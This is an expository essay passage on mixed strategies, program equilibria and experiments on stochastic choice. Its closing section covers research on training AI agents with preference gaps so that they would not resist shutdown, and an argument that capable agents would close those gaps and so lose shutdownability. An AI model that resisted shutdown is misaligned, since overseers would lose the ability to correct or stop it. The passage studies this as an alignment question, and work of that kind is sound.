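Players can sometimes get higher payoffs from a shared signal if they commit to following it before they see it. Forges and Ray, in their 2024 review of Aumann's paper, describe a game from Moulin and Vial in which the only correlated equilibrium gives each player 3. If both players let a device choose for them before they learn what it will select, each expects 4, and a player who refuses while the other accepts expects at most 8/3. The same device would not work if it only recommended choices, because in one of its three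 outcomes a player gets 2 by obeying but could get 4 by disobeying.

### When a team draws as one

Members of a team have the same goal, so they don't need a reason to obey a signal, but they still need a shared draw to correlate their actions. Let $A_1, \dots, A_n$ be the members' sets of pure policies. A team that draws as one can use any distribution in

$$\Delta(A_1 \times \dots \times A_n),$$

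whereas a team whose members each draw alone is limited to

$$\Delta(A_1) \times \dots \times \Delta(A_n).$$

The forgetful agent's Monday and Tuesday selves are in effect a team of two, so the Sunday coin differs from the morning coin in the same way.

The advantage of a shared draw grows with the team. Suppose $n$ couriers must all cross a river by the same one of two bridges, and an opponent who can't see them blocks one. If they all follow one fair toss, they succeed half the time, whatever the opponent does. If each courier draws privately, they can guarantee a success probability of at most $1/2^n$, which is 1/1024 for ten couriers. This follows from extending the calculation for the forgetful agent's guessing game to $n$ choices.

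A team that shares a draw must get the result to every member before they act, without the opponent learning it. One courier can toss a coin and send the result over a secure channel, or the couriers can toss it before they separate and each remember the result. If they cross every day, they need a list of tosses, one for each day. They could also use a public event, such as whether the noon temperature is an even number of degrees, but an opponent who knows the rule can check the temperature too. In chicken, whatever makes the draw must also show each driver only part of the result.

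Tewolde and colleagues treat a team with limited communication as a single "meta-player" with imperfect recall. They exclude mixed strategies, so their model fits couriers who separated without tossing a coin, but it underestimates what couriers with a common list can guarantee.

### Programs that run each other

Players can also coordinate by letting others read their strategies. In a program game, each player submits a computer program that receives the other programs' source code and returns an action. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game. In an interview with Filan, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld illustrates the idea with a prisoner's dilemma in which each player can give the other $3 (cooperate) or take $1 (defect). Defecting earns a player $1 more whatever the other does, but each gets $3 if both cooperate and only $1 if both defect.

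The earliest solution was a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets $3, and neither can gain by submitting anything else. But one extra space in either program makes both defect.

A player could instead submit a program that runs the other program and copies its action. If both players do this, the first program runs the second, which runs the first, and they never finish. Oesterheld's solution, which he sets out as pseudocode in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), adds a random stop:

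1. With a small probability $\epsilon$, cooperate without running the other program.
2. Otherwise, run the other program against this one and copy its action.

Suppose both players submit this program with $\epsilon = 0.1$. The first player's program has a 90% chance of simulating the second's, which has a 90% chance of simulating the first's, and so on. The chance of at least $k$ simulations is $0.9^k$, which shrinks towards zero, so the chain ends with probability 1, after nine simulations on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each earlier program copies the action of the one it simulated, so the first player cooperates. The second player's program runs a separate chain, probably of a different length, and also cooperates.

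To see whether a player could do better, let the other player submit a program that cooperates with probability $p$. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability $\epsilon + (1-\epsilon)p$, and the other player expects

$$(1-p) + 3\,[\epsilon + (1-\epsilon)p] = 1 + 3\epsilon + (2 - 3\epsilon)p.$$

This increases with $p$ as long as $\epsilon$ is below 2/3, so the best reply is to always cooperate, which earns $3. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, always defecting earns only $1.30.

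The stop has to be random because each program in the chain receives the same input, the other program's code, and can't tell how many simulations it is inside. A deterministic program would therefore do the same thing at every level, just as an absent-minded driver with a deterministic policy does the same thing at every intersection. It would either always simulate and never finish, or never simulate and be unable to reward cooperation.

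### More than two players

Oesterheld's program runs into trouble if it has to simulate two opponents. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, each run starts 1.8 new simulations on average, so they multiply faster than they stop. The probability $h$ that the whole process finishes satisfies

$$h = \epsilon + (1-\epsilon)h^2,$$

because the program either stops at once or needs both of its simulations to finish. The smaller solution is $\epsilon/(1-\epsilon) = 1/9$, and this is the actual probability of finishing.

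The program could simulate one opponent chosen at random. This works in a three-player prisoner's dilemma, where a program can punish everyone by defecting. It fails if the program must punish only the player who defected first, because a player who defects in a simulation may be punishing someone else.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves the problem by treating randomness as an input. Each program receives an endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Its "time step" is the number of entries before the first one below $\epsilon$. If the time step is zero, the program acts without simulating anyone. Otherwise, it runs all the programs, including itself, on the same list with the first entry removed, then with the first two removed, and so on until the entry below $\epsilon$ comes first. It then bases its action on everything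 the programs did in these simulations.

For example, if $\epsilon = 0.1$ and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.81, 0.04, the program is at time step 3. It simulates everyone at time steps 2, 1 and 0. Every branch of the simulation stops at 0.04, however many players there are, so no chain is longer than three. Many of the runs are duplicates, so the programs can save time by storing the results.

If the players share one list, their actual programs are all at the same time step and base their actions on the same record. The process then works like a repeated game that ends with probability $\epsilon$ after each round, where only the last round really happens. Cooper and colleagues prove that, with a shared list and a small enough $\epsilon$, these programs can support any outcome in which each player expects more than their minimax value, even if it requires correlated actions. A player's minimax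 value is the most they can secure if the others choose independent strategies to keep their payoff as low as possible. In chicken, this value is 2, so even the outcome where both drivers always swerve and get 6 is a program equilibrium.

The programs in this proof also punish players for using private randomness. Oesterheld gives the example of a player who has to choose a password. Everyone can predict a password drawn from the shared list, but the other programs may punish the player for drawing one privately. He also acknowledges to Filan that the comparison with repeated games depends on everyone using the same list and the same $\epsilon$. If their values of $\epsilon$ differ slightly, the programs still finish, but the guarantee no longer follows.

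### What private lists can't do

Without a shared list, each program can pass its own private list to all its simulations. The simulations still stop together, because every branch within one program's simulation uses the same list. However, the actual programs work from different records. One may have simulated a defection that another has not. Oesterheld calls the simulated history "complete fiction".

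Cooper and colleagues show the effect with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. Each can cooperate, defect or hire a lawyer. If all cooperate, each gets 10. Pirate 1 gets 14 by defecting, unless both others hire lawyers. In that case everyone gets 9, whatever she does. If only one of them hires a lawyer, her payoff doesn't change.

With a shared list, the other two can both hire lawyers as soon as their record contains a defection by pirate 1. She gains 4 if the real round is the one where she first defects and loses 1 if it comes later, so defecting benefits her only if $\epsilon$ is above 1/5.

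With private lists, she can submit a program that looks at the entry just after the small number that stops the count, and defects if that entry is below 3/4. Removing numbers from the front of the list leaves this entry unchanged. Within any one list, she therefore defects either at every time step or at none. Pirate 2's record shows no defection a quarter of the time, and the same is true of pirate 3's, independently. The two of them both hire lawyers at most 9/16 of the time, and whether they do is unrelated to whether pirate 1 really defects. If they punish her as often as they can, she expects

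$$\tfrac{9}{16} \times 9 + \tfrac{7}{16}\left(\tfrac{3}{4} \times 14 + \tfrac{1}{4} \times 10\right) = 10.75,$$

which is more than the 10 she gets by cooperating. Punishing her by defecting instead still leaves her with about 10.66.

Better simulations would not solve this. Cooper and colleagues prove that no programs that learn about each other only by simulation, and use only private randomness, can make certain cooperation an equilibrium here. (They exclude programs that refuse to finish as a punishment.) Each program has a random depth, the longest chain of simulations it starts, and it can notice a defection only if the defector was at a smaller depth. Let $t$ be the greatest depth that pirate 1 reaches at least 3/4 of the time, and suppose she defects whenever she is at depth $t$ or more. The others can't deter her by defecting, because she would still expect at least ¾ × 14 = 10.5.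 They have to use lawyers. If she defects with probability $p$ and pirate 2 notices with probability $s$, deterring her requires

$$4p(1-s) \le s,$$

even if pirate 3 always notices. Since $p$ is at least 3/4, $s$ must be too, so pirate 2 must reach depth $t+1$ at least 3/4 of the time. But pirate 2 could then use the same trick, and to deter him pirate 1 would have to reach depth $t+2$ at least 3/4 of the time. That contradicts the choice of $t$.

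Programs that compare source code can still get the pirates to cooperate fully without a shared list, by a theorem Moshe Tennenholtz proved in 2004. Private lists are also enough for simulation if each player's action adds a separate amount to everyone's payoff, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Expected payoffs then depend only on the odds of each player's actions, so correlation makes no difference.

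In some two-player games, extra simulations can replace a shared list. Suppose the first player can keep $3 or send it to the second, who receives double and can either return $4 of the $6 or keep it all. The second player submits a program that never simulates anyone and returns the $4 with probability $f$. If the first player's program simulates it once and sends the money only if the simulation returns the $4, the second player expects $f(6-4f)$ dollars. This peaks at $2.25 when $f = 3/4$, so the second player earns more by sometimes keeping everything. If the first player's program instead runs two independent simulations and requires both to return the $4, the second player expects $f^2(6-4f)$, which is highest at $f = 1$. Cooper and colleagues leave open exactly which outcomes simulation can support with private randomness.

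### Taking a shared draw for separate coins

A result that relies on a shared draw can fail unnoticed if each agent tosses its own coin instead. In chicken, each driver drives on with probability 1/3 in both the correlated and the independent equilibrium, so checking each driver separately would not reveal that the referee had gone. The average payoff would fall only from 5 to 14/3, but the probability of a crash would rise from zero to 1/9. For the ten couriers, the same mistake would reduce the chance of success from one in two to about one in a thousand.

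In the pirate example, the mistake concerns whether cooperation is stable. If the players read the theorem for shared lists and then gave each program its own random-number generator, the programs would still cooperate with each other. But the players might wrongly believe that nobody could gain by submitting a different program, when pirate 1 could.

Players who lack a shared list may be able to create one. Cooper and colleagues suggest that each player draw a random number before the game and write it into their program. The programs can read each other's code, add the numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point, so that 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. If the other players draw uniformly and independently, no player can bias the result by choosing a particular number. Players must choose their numbers before seeing anyone else's, because a player who had seen the others could pick whichever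 number gave the result they wanted.

In practice, each player would write in a finite seed, and the programs would use the combined seed to generate the list, so there would be a highest possible time step. A program that detected it was at that step could infer that it was not in a simulation and defect without being caught. Cooper and colleagues hope that long enough seeds would make this impractical to exploit, but leave the question to future work.

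## What does random-looking behaviour say about an agent?

In the examples so far, we knew how each agent randomised. An observer usually has only a record of what an agent did, and very different agents can leave the same record. Game theory has a version of this problem, because theorists disagree about what the probabilities in a mixed strategy describe.

### Does anyone toss the coin?

In the game of matching pennies, Ann and Bob each place a coin on the table, heads or tails up, without seeing the other's choice. If the coins match, Ann wins Bob's coin. Otherwise, Bob wins Ann's. In the only Nash equilibrium, each chooses heads with probability 1/2. If we take this literally, both players toss their coins.

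Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, asks when a rational agent should strictly prefer a coin toss to every alternative, and finds few cases. Matching pennies is not obviously one of them. If Bob is equally likely to choose either side, Ann wins half the time whatever she does, so choosing Heads every time is as good as tossing her coin.

Ann might still toss the coin for safety. If she chose Heads with probability 0.75 and Bob knew it, he would always choose Tails, and she would lose three rounds in four. Zollman objects that this gives Bob an unexplained ability to know when Ann changes her strategy, much like Death's foresight in Damascus. Poker players can gain such knowledge in a more ordinary way, by playing each other for years. The professional player Annie Duke once faced Erik Seidel, who knew her play well and adapted faster than she could. She stopped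 trying to outguess him, chose a strategy that limited her worst-case loss, and won.

But Duke only needed Seidel to be uncertain about her next move, which did not require her to be uncertain about it herself. Zollman illustrates the difference with a simplified version of a poker game that Richard Bellman and David Blackwell analysed in 1949. Two players each put $1 in the pot. The bettor has a hidden card with a random number between 0 and 1, and the responder's card is face up. The bettor can bet $2 or nothing. If he bets, the responder can fold and lose her $1, or match the bet, in which case the higher card wins.

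Suppose the responder's card is 0.5. The bettor should always bet with a higher card and should bluff half the time with a lower one. One bet in three is then a bluff, so matching it costs the responder ⅔ × 3 − ⅓ × 3 = 1 dollar on average, the same as folding. The bettor can bluff this often without tossing a coin, by bluffing with every card below 0.25 and never with a card between 0.25 and 0.5. The responder can't see his card, so she faces the same odds even though his policy is pure.

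### Harsanyi's purification

John Harsanyi showed in 1973 that in most games a player can appear to randomise without doing so, a result game theorists call purification. He assumed that each player's payoffs vary slightly for private reasons, such as mood. Each player chooses the best action for their current mood, but the other player can't observe that mood and so sees what looks like a mixed strategy.

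In Zollman's example, Ann gets an extra payoff of $\varepsilon\delta_A$ whenever she chooses Heads, and Bob gets $\varepsilon\delta_B$ whenever he does. Both players know $\varepsilon$, which scales these extra payoffs. The numbers $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$ are drawn independently and uniformly between −1 and 2, and each player sees only their own.

Let $p$ be the probability that Bob chooses Heads and $q$ the probability that Ann does. Heads is worth $2p - 1 + \varepsilon\delta_A$ to Ann and Tails is worth $1 - 2p$, so she chooses Heads if

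$$\delta_A \ge \frac{2 - 4p}{\varepsilon}.$$

By the same reasoning, Bob chooses Heads if $\delta_B \ge (4q-2)/\varepsilon$. A uniform draw between −1 and 2 is at least $x$ with probability $(2-x)/3$, for any $x$ in that range, which gives two equations:

$$q = \frac{1}{3}\left(2 - \frac{2-4p}{\varepsilon}\right), \qquad p = \frac{1}{3}\left(2 - \frac{4q-2}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

The solutions approach 1/2 as the private differences shrink.

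| Size of the private differences ($\varepsilon$) | Ann chooses Heads | Bob chooses Heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 48% |
| 0.1 | 51.3% | 48.9% |
| 0.01 | 50.1% | 49.9% |

(The formula Zollman prints has the same limit but wrongly gives both players the same odds when $\varepsilon$ is above zero.)

This removes the objection that Ann has no reason to keep to the equilibrium odds. She acts on her mood, which almost always gives her a strict preference, and the odds follow from how moods vary. Zollman points out that this helps people who model behaviour but not those who hoped to justify tossing a coin, since nobody in the model tosses one.

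Ann's mood works like the random seed of a mixed strategy, except that it also affects how much she likes each action. This difference from a coin toss can be tested. If Ann had to choose again before her mood or her beliefs about Bob changed, she would make the same choice, whereas a second toss could come out differently.

### Beliefs and populations

Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger (1995) described a third interpretation, in which "players do not randomize; each player chooses some definite action". The probabilities in Ann's mixed strategy describe Bob's uncertainty about what she will do. According to Zollman, this interpretation is now close to a consensus among game theorists who study players' knowledge and beliefs.

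On this interpretation, an equilibrium is a set of beliefs that fit together, so we don't need to explain why Ann would toss a coin. But a mixed strategy is no longer something Ann can adopt. If the other players have different beliefs about what she will do, she has no single mixed strategy unless the theory requires them to agree. Zollman calls the interpretation fruitful but sets it aside because it doesn't address whether an agent should randomise.

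In evolutionary game theory, the probabilities in a mixed strategy are often frequencies in a population. A mixed strategy of half Heads and half Tails can describe a population in which half the members always choose Heads and the other half always choose Tails. This is not a reason for any individual to randomise.

The El Farol Bar problem shows that a group can behave in much the same way overall whether or not its members randomise. The bar is pleasant unless it is too crowded. Suppose the right number of visitors is about 60 out of 100 residents. The same 60 people could go every Thursday, or each resident could go with a probability of about 0.6. Average attendance is similar, but under the first arrangement 40 people never go. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart argued that in cases like this only a random rule is easy for everyone to adopt, because any other rule would have to specify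 who stays at home, which is complicated and seems unfair. This gives the community a reason to recommend randomising, but a resident who expects the others to follow the rule has no reason to prefer randomising to simply going or staying at home.

The four interpretations differ in what they imply if the agent faces the same choice again at once.

| What the probabilities describe | Source of the variation | Second choice, made at once |
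|---|---|---|
| A coin toss | The agent's random device | May differ from the first |
| Private payoff differences | The agent's mood or circumstances | The same, unless these change |
| Other players' beliefs | Their ignorance of the agent | No prediction |
| Frequencies in a population | Which member happens to be playing | The same |

### Picking and randomising

A shopper who takes one of several identical tins from a shelf has no reason to prefer that tin to the others. Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser called this picking, as opposed to choosing, in a 1977 article that Zollman draws on. As with indifference, picking neither implies randomising nor follows from it, because picking depends on a person's reasons and randomising depends on probabilities. For example, a shopper who always takes the nearest tin is still picking, even though her behaviour is entirely predictable.

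Tossing a coin does not free an agent from having to pick. If two options are exactly tied, then tossing a fair coin, tossing a biased coin and every other way of randomising between them are tied with both, so an agent who could not pick between two options now has to pick from infinitely many. Zollman notes that this does not explain why people often go out of their way to find a coin and want it to be fair.

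It is unclear how often real options are exactly tied. Montaigne thought that some difference, however slight, always attracts us to one of them. People also toss coins to find out which option they prefer. The Danish poet Piet Hein advised anyone who can't decide to spin a penny and notice, while it is in the air, which result they hope for. A person who follows this advice can ignore how the coin lands, so the toss doesn't randomise their choice.

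An outside observer can easily confuse these cases. A shopper who always takes the nearest tin will seem to choose at random if shop assistants rearrange the tins every night, and will seem to prefer one tin if they don't.

### Tea and coffee

Economists call behaviour stochastic when a person makes different choices from the same options on different occasions, so they cannot detect it by observing one choice per person.

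Suppose a café asks each customer once whether they would like tea or coffee, and half say tea. It could be that half the customers always drink tea and the other half always drink coffee, or that every customer tosses a fair coin. If the customers come at random from a large population, their first answers follow exactly the same distribution in both cases, so asking more people once each won't distinguish them. Asking the same people again will, because customers who always choose the same drink never switch, while those who toss a coin switch half the time.

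More generally, let each customer have some probability $\theta$ of choosing tea, independently each time. The first round shows only the average of $\theta$ across customers, which we can call $m$. The share who switch in the second round is

$$\mathbb{E}[2\theta(1-\theta)] = 2m(1-m) - 2\,\mathrm{Var}(\theta),$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(\theta)$, the variance, measures how much customers differ from one another. With $m = 1/2$, the variance is 1/4 for the fixed drinkers, so nobody switches, and zero for the coin tossers, so half of them do. If half the customers choose tea with probability 0.9 and the rest with probability 0.1, 18% switch. These populations correspond to the Sunday coin, the morning coin and the two bent coins, with Monday and Tuesday as the two rounds.

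The second round shows how much each customer's choices vary, but not why. A customer who switches may have tossed a coin, changed her mind about what she likes, or said the wrong word.

### Three explanations for inconsistent choices

In a random utility model, the agent draws a preference and then chooses the best option according to it. If $\mu$ is the distribution over utility functions, the probability of choosing $x$ from a menu $S$ is

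$$P(x \mid S) = \mu\{u : u(x) > u(y) \text{ for every other } y \text{ in } S\}.$$

The formula does not specify when customers draw their tastes. If each customer draws once and keeps that taste for life, we get the fixed drinkers. If each draws a new taste every morning, half of them switch drinks from one day to the next, like people who toss coins, although each always takes the drink they prefer at that moment.

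A second explanation is that preferences stay the same but the agent makes errors in acting on them. In the drift diffusion model, which comes from psychology, a person choosing between two options receives a stream of noisy evidence about which is better. The running total drifts towards the better option, faster if the difference in value is large, and the person chooses when it crosses a threshold in either direction. Noise sometimes pushes it across the wrong one. Many economists use a simpler formula, the logit, in which the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

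$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u(x) - u(y))}}.$$

The person takes the worse option 12% of the time when the utility difference is 2, and 38% of the time when it is 0.5. The same formula can also describe random utility, because a random term added to an option's value may represent a passing change in taste or a mistake.

The third explanation, which Machina proposed in 1985, is that people randomise on purpose because they prefer a mixture to any single option. Zollman gives an example of how they could come to prefer one. A traveller cares about both his family and his career and doesn't know how to weigh them. A late flight scores 1 for his family and 0 for his career, and an early flight scores 0 for his family and 1 for his career. If he judges each option by the lower of its two scores, each flight is worth 0, but choosing by a fair coin is worth 1/2, because its expected score is 1/2 for both.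 The coin helps for the same reason as it did with Ellsberg's urn, except that the traveller is unsure about his values instead of the facts.

Under the third explanation, adding an option can make an existing one more likely to be chosen, which random utility rules out. Suppose the traveller first chooses between the late flight and a midday flight that is worth 0.45 on both counts. He always takes the midday flight, since any chance of the late one would lower the value for his career. Now the airline adds the early flight. A coin toss between late and early is worth 0.5 on both counts, so he tosses the coin, and his probability of taking the late flight rises from 0 to 1/2.

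Under random utility, adding an option can never make an existing one more likely to be chosen, a property economists call regularity. Any utility function that ranks the late flight first among three flights still ranks it first when one of the others is removed. *Deliberately Stochastic* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger, Ortoleva and colleagues, 2019) shows that its model of deliberate randomising necessarily violates regularity.

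### Asking the same question three times in a row

Experimenters had long known that people change their answers when a question is repeated later. Agranov and Ortoleva (2017), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, added a condition in which subjects knew that the question was about to be repeated. A passing mood should not change within a few seconds, and someone who has just weighed two options has no reason to weigh them again. If the subjects still changed their answers, they probably did so deliberately.

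The subjects, 80 students in Los Angeles, chose between pairs of lotteries. Each lottery had four equally likely prizes, in tokens worth five cents. In three of the ten questions, one lottery was better by any standard, because it gave at least as good a chance of reaching every prize level. In three "easy" questions, such as 23, 23, 30 or 30 tokens against 5, 5, 5 or 31, one lottery was clearly more attractive. In the four "hard" questions, such as 38, 38, 38 or 77 tokens against 16, 16, 94 or 94, neither stood out.

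In the first part of the experiment, each question asked subjects to choose between two lotteries and appeared three times, far apart and without warning. It also appeared once with a third option, a coin toss between the lotteries that cost one token. Later, subjects answered seven of the questions three times in a row, knowing that the questions would repeat. The experimenters paid for only one randomly selected round from these two parts, so subjects could not build a portfolio by varying their answers.

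When the repetitions were far apart, 90% of subjects changed their answer to at least one question, and 71% did when the repetitions were in a row. Almost all the changes were on hard questions. For each hard question, between 33% and 48% of subjects gave different answers when it came up three times in a row, compared with at most 6% for any other question.

| Changed answers when repetitions were far apart | Changed answers when they were in a row | Share of subjects |
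|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 61% |
| Yes | No | 23% |
| No | No | 6% |
| Other patterns | | 10% |

The 61% also excludes anyone who chose inconsistently on a question where one lottery was better by any standard. Agranov and Ortoleva attribute the 61%'s behaviour to deliberate randomising. Either random utility or errors could explain the choices of the 23%.

The 71% figure is less striking than it looks, because it includes anyone who changed an answer even once. A person who slipped on one hard answer in ten would have a 72% chance of being inconsistent on at least one of the four questions. But slips should have been as common on the easy questions, where subjects hardly ever changed their answers. Two independent readers classified the questionnaires of subjects who had given different answers to a question repeated in a row, and agreed on 52 of them. Of those 52 subjects, 41 said they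 had changed their answers deliberately, and most of these mentioned hedging, diversification or differences in risk. Six said they had changed their minds, and one had been indifferent.

Response times also suggest that subjects were not reconsidering the problem. When a hard question was asked three times in a row, the median subject took 7 seconds to answer the first time and 2 seconds each of the next two times. Agranov and Ortoleva found no statistically significant difference between these later times and the corresponding times on the question where one lottery was better by any standard.

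The result also holds with larger stakes and with choices that don't involve lotteries. With prizes ten times as large, half of 26 students at the California Institute of Technology changed their answers to one of the hard questions. At another university, 34% of 47 students did so when choosing between payments at different dates, and 42% of 57 did so when dividing money between themselves and two others.

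Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that their test assumes tastes stay the same between two consecutive answers. If tastes can change that quickly, random utility could explain everything they found.

It is also unclear whether these subjects made any random draw themselves. A subject could follow a pure policy by deciding in advance to answer "first lottery, second lottery, first lottery". The experimenters then selected a round at random, and if it was one of those three, their draw gave the subject the first lottery with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3. The results are evidence that many people like to end up with a mixture, but not that anyone chose randomly in their head. The costly coin is a more direct test of whether people want to randomise, and 29% of subjects chose it at least once.

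### Deliberate mixing or near-ties?

Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, argue that most inconsistency in people's choices comes from errors, which are more common when options are similar in value and therefore harder to compare. Psychologists have found the same pattern when people judge which of two lines is longer or which of two lights is brighter.

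Agranov and Ortoleva had rejected this explanation because differences in expected utility predicted little once they accounted for whether a question was hard. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reply that the design could not separate the effect of these differences from the effect of difficulty. The two lotteries' average prizes differed by at most 7.25 tokens in the hard questions and by at least 15 in the easy ones, so the label "hard" already gave almost all the information about the size of the difference.

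Their first experiment used 57 pairs of lotteries. They estimated each person's utility function from 20 pairs and tested it on the other 37, of which 30 had intermediate differences. People chose less consistently the closer the two lotteries were in estimated utility. When the analysis included only the seven pairs from the earlier experiment, this effect could not be distinguished from the difference between hard and easy pairs, as the researchers had predicted.

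Participants could also explicitly choose to randomise at no cost, and they did so more often near a tie. This alone does not count against deliberate randomising. Someone who enjoys a mixture gives up little by mixing two nearly equal options and a lot by mixing a good one with a bad one, so they too should mix mostly near ties. Participants' repeated choices are stronger evidence against it. The tasks let them reproduce their preferred mixture exactly by varying their answers to repeated questions, but the proportions of their answers did not match the mixtures they said they wanted. Their inconsistency was therefore not a way of carrying out those mixtures.

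In a second experiment, halving all the prizes made people choose a free coin toss more often, because it brought the two lotteries closer together. In a third, with 221 participants, charging for the toss sharply reduced its use. People paid for a toss only 4.5% of the time, and 165 participants never did.

The two teams' findings conflict less than their conclusions. About a quarter of the 221 people paid for a coin at least once, close to the 29% in the earlier experiment. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that some people like to randomise when offered the option. Their evidence on inconsistency comes mainly from questions repeated far apart, where errors are the more plausible explanation. Errors do not so easily explain why people change their answers seconds later, after the experimenter has announced the repetition.

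People also seem to choose to randomise in many cases where they are not exactly indifferent. For *Ranges of Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva gave subjects lists of questions in which one option stayed the same and the other improved from row to row. Most subjects chose to randomise in most of the questions. If the other option gets strictly better with each row, a person who randomised only when exactly indifferent would do so in at most one row of each list.

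### Indifference, indecision and experimentation

Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, ask which patterns of choice probabilities could come from a person with one fixed preference ranking who varies her choices for one of three reasons. She may be indifferent between the best options, unable to compare them, or curious enough to try an inferior option occasionally.

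The test for indifference requires a complete ranking of the options, with ties allowed, such that the person sometimes chooses each of the top-ranked options on every menu and never chooses any other. Three patterns of choice among tea, fresh coffee and stale coffee illustrate the test.

| Menu | First pattern | Second pattern | Third pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea or fresh coffee | Tea 50% | Tea 99% | Tea 50% |
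| Tea or stale coffee | Tea 100% | Tea 100% | Tea 50% |
| Fresh or stale coffee | Fresh 100% | Fresh 100% | Fresh 100% |
| All three | Tea 50%, fresh 50% | Tea 99%, fresh 1% | Tea 50%, fresh 50% |

The first pattern passes because she can rank tea and fresh coffee equally, and both above stale coffee. The third fails because, if she were indifferent between tea and each kind of coffee, she would also have to be indifferent between the two coffees, yet she always chooses the fresh one. A more natural explanation is that she can compare the coffees with each other but not with tea.

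The second pattern also passes, because the test depends only on whether each probability is positive. But someone who chooses tea 99 times out of 100 probably prefers tea and occasionally makes a mistake or is in an unusual mood. Ok and Tserenjigmid therefore treat the test as necessary but not sufficient. Failing it rules out indifference as the only explanation, but passing it does not show that the person is indifferent. Anyone who chooses each option in every menu at least some of the time passes automatically, with all the options treated as tied.

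Choices are compatible with experimentation only if the person takes better options more often than worse ones. Ok and Tserenjigmid prove that if the random terms in a standard random utility model are independent and have the same distribution, the resulting choices are always compatible both with experimentation and with randomising only between options the person does not strictly rank. Errors around a fixed utility function can therefore produce choice frequencies that pass both tests, even though the person was neither experimenting nor undecided.

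## Does choosing at random show that an agent lacks a preference?

Random choices are ambiguous evidence about preferences, but a definition can remove the ambiguity. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) define preference by behaviour, so that an agent prefers X to Y if and only if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if and only if it would choose between them at random. They use this definition because they want to train AI systems to behave in a certain way, and because we would not normally say that a person who picks X only 60% of the time prefers it.

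An agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways. It may be indifferent, treating them as equal, or it may have a preferential gap, neither ranking one above the other nor treating them as equal. Thornley and colleagues tell these apart by improving one option slightly. An indifferent agent will always take the improved option, but an agent with a gap may go on choosing at random. The tea drinker who chose at random between tea and coffee, whether the coffee was fresh or stale, but always took fresh coffee over stale, has such a gap. Preferences with at least one gap are incomplete. No utility function can represent her preferences, because it would have to give tea the same number as both coffees while giving fresh coffee a higher number than stale.

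Thornley and colleagues want to build agents with gaps in their preferences because they think such agents would not resist shutdown. Critics argue that a capable agent would close these gaps using a random draw made in advance.

### The pizza contract

Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, imagine two people, John and David, who share a pizza. When someone offers them a different one, they swap only if both prefer it. Their utilities are:

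| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. As a pair, they therefore have a preference gap between anchovy and each of the other two. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

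Suppose David and John start with mushroom or anchovy, with equal probability, and receive one offer: anchovy if they have mushroom, or pepperoni if they have anchovy. With both vetoes, they keep what they have, so David expects 2 and John 1.5. If they agree beforehand to give up both vetoes, they end up with anchovy or pepperoni, so David expects 2.5 and John 2. Both gain because pepperoni replaces mushroom, while anchovy remains as likely as before.

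This simple agreement doesn't always work. If they start with anchovy three times in four, giving up both vetoes would make David worse off, so he would not sign. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising the contract. As soon as John and David sign, a random draw determines which vetoes they lose. In this case, John can give up his veto for certain and David his with probability 1/3.

| Contract | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David expects | John expects |
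|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| David gives his up with probability 1/3 | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 2.75 | 1.5 |

After the draw, a utility function can represent the pair's choices. If David has lost his veto, they rank pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. If he has kept it, they rank anchovy and pepperoni equally, both above mushroom.

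Wentworth and Lorell generalise the argument to any system that prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them. The system can add the missing preferences at random, with probabilities chosen so that C stays as likely as before and some probability moves from A to B. They conclude that such preferences are unstable, because the system has an incentive to commit itself to more complete ones until it maximises a utility function. If they are right, incomplete preferences cannot keep an AI system shutdownable unless someone finds a way around the argument.

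They present the argument as intuitive rather than rigorous, and list several weaknesses. One is that John and David look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. Another is that John and David must agree about which offers are likely, or there may be no probabilities that suit them both.

The pair could make the same gain without an early draw. David could wait for the offer of pepperoni and then accept it with probability 1/3, which would produce the same probabilities as the last row of the table. With John's concession, the pair would still rank anchovy above mushroom. But they would keep choosing at random between anchovy and pepperoni, so they would still lack a preference between them by the behavioural definition. With the early draw, they have a one-in-three chance of acquiring a fixed preference for pepperoni.

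### A choice rule that avoids the loss

Thornley and colleagues point out that philosophers and economists have devised principles for agents with incomplete preferences who make a series of choices, citing Thornley's essay *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) among others. On this view, the loss in the pizza example comes from the rule "keep what you have unless you prefer the alternative", and an agent can replace that rule without forming the preferences it lacks.

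Petersen (2023) supplies such a rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. The agent compares whole plans instead of single swaps. It can follow any plan that is acceptable at the time of choosing, unless that plan was previously worse than another plan that is acceptable at that time.

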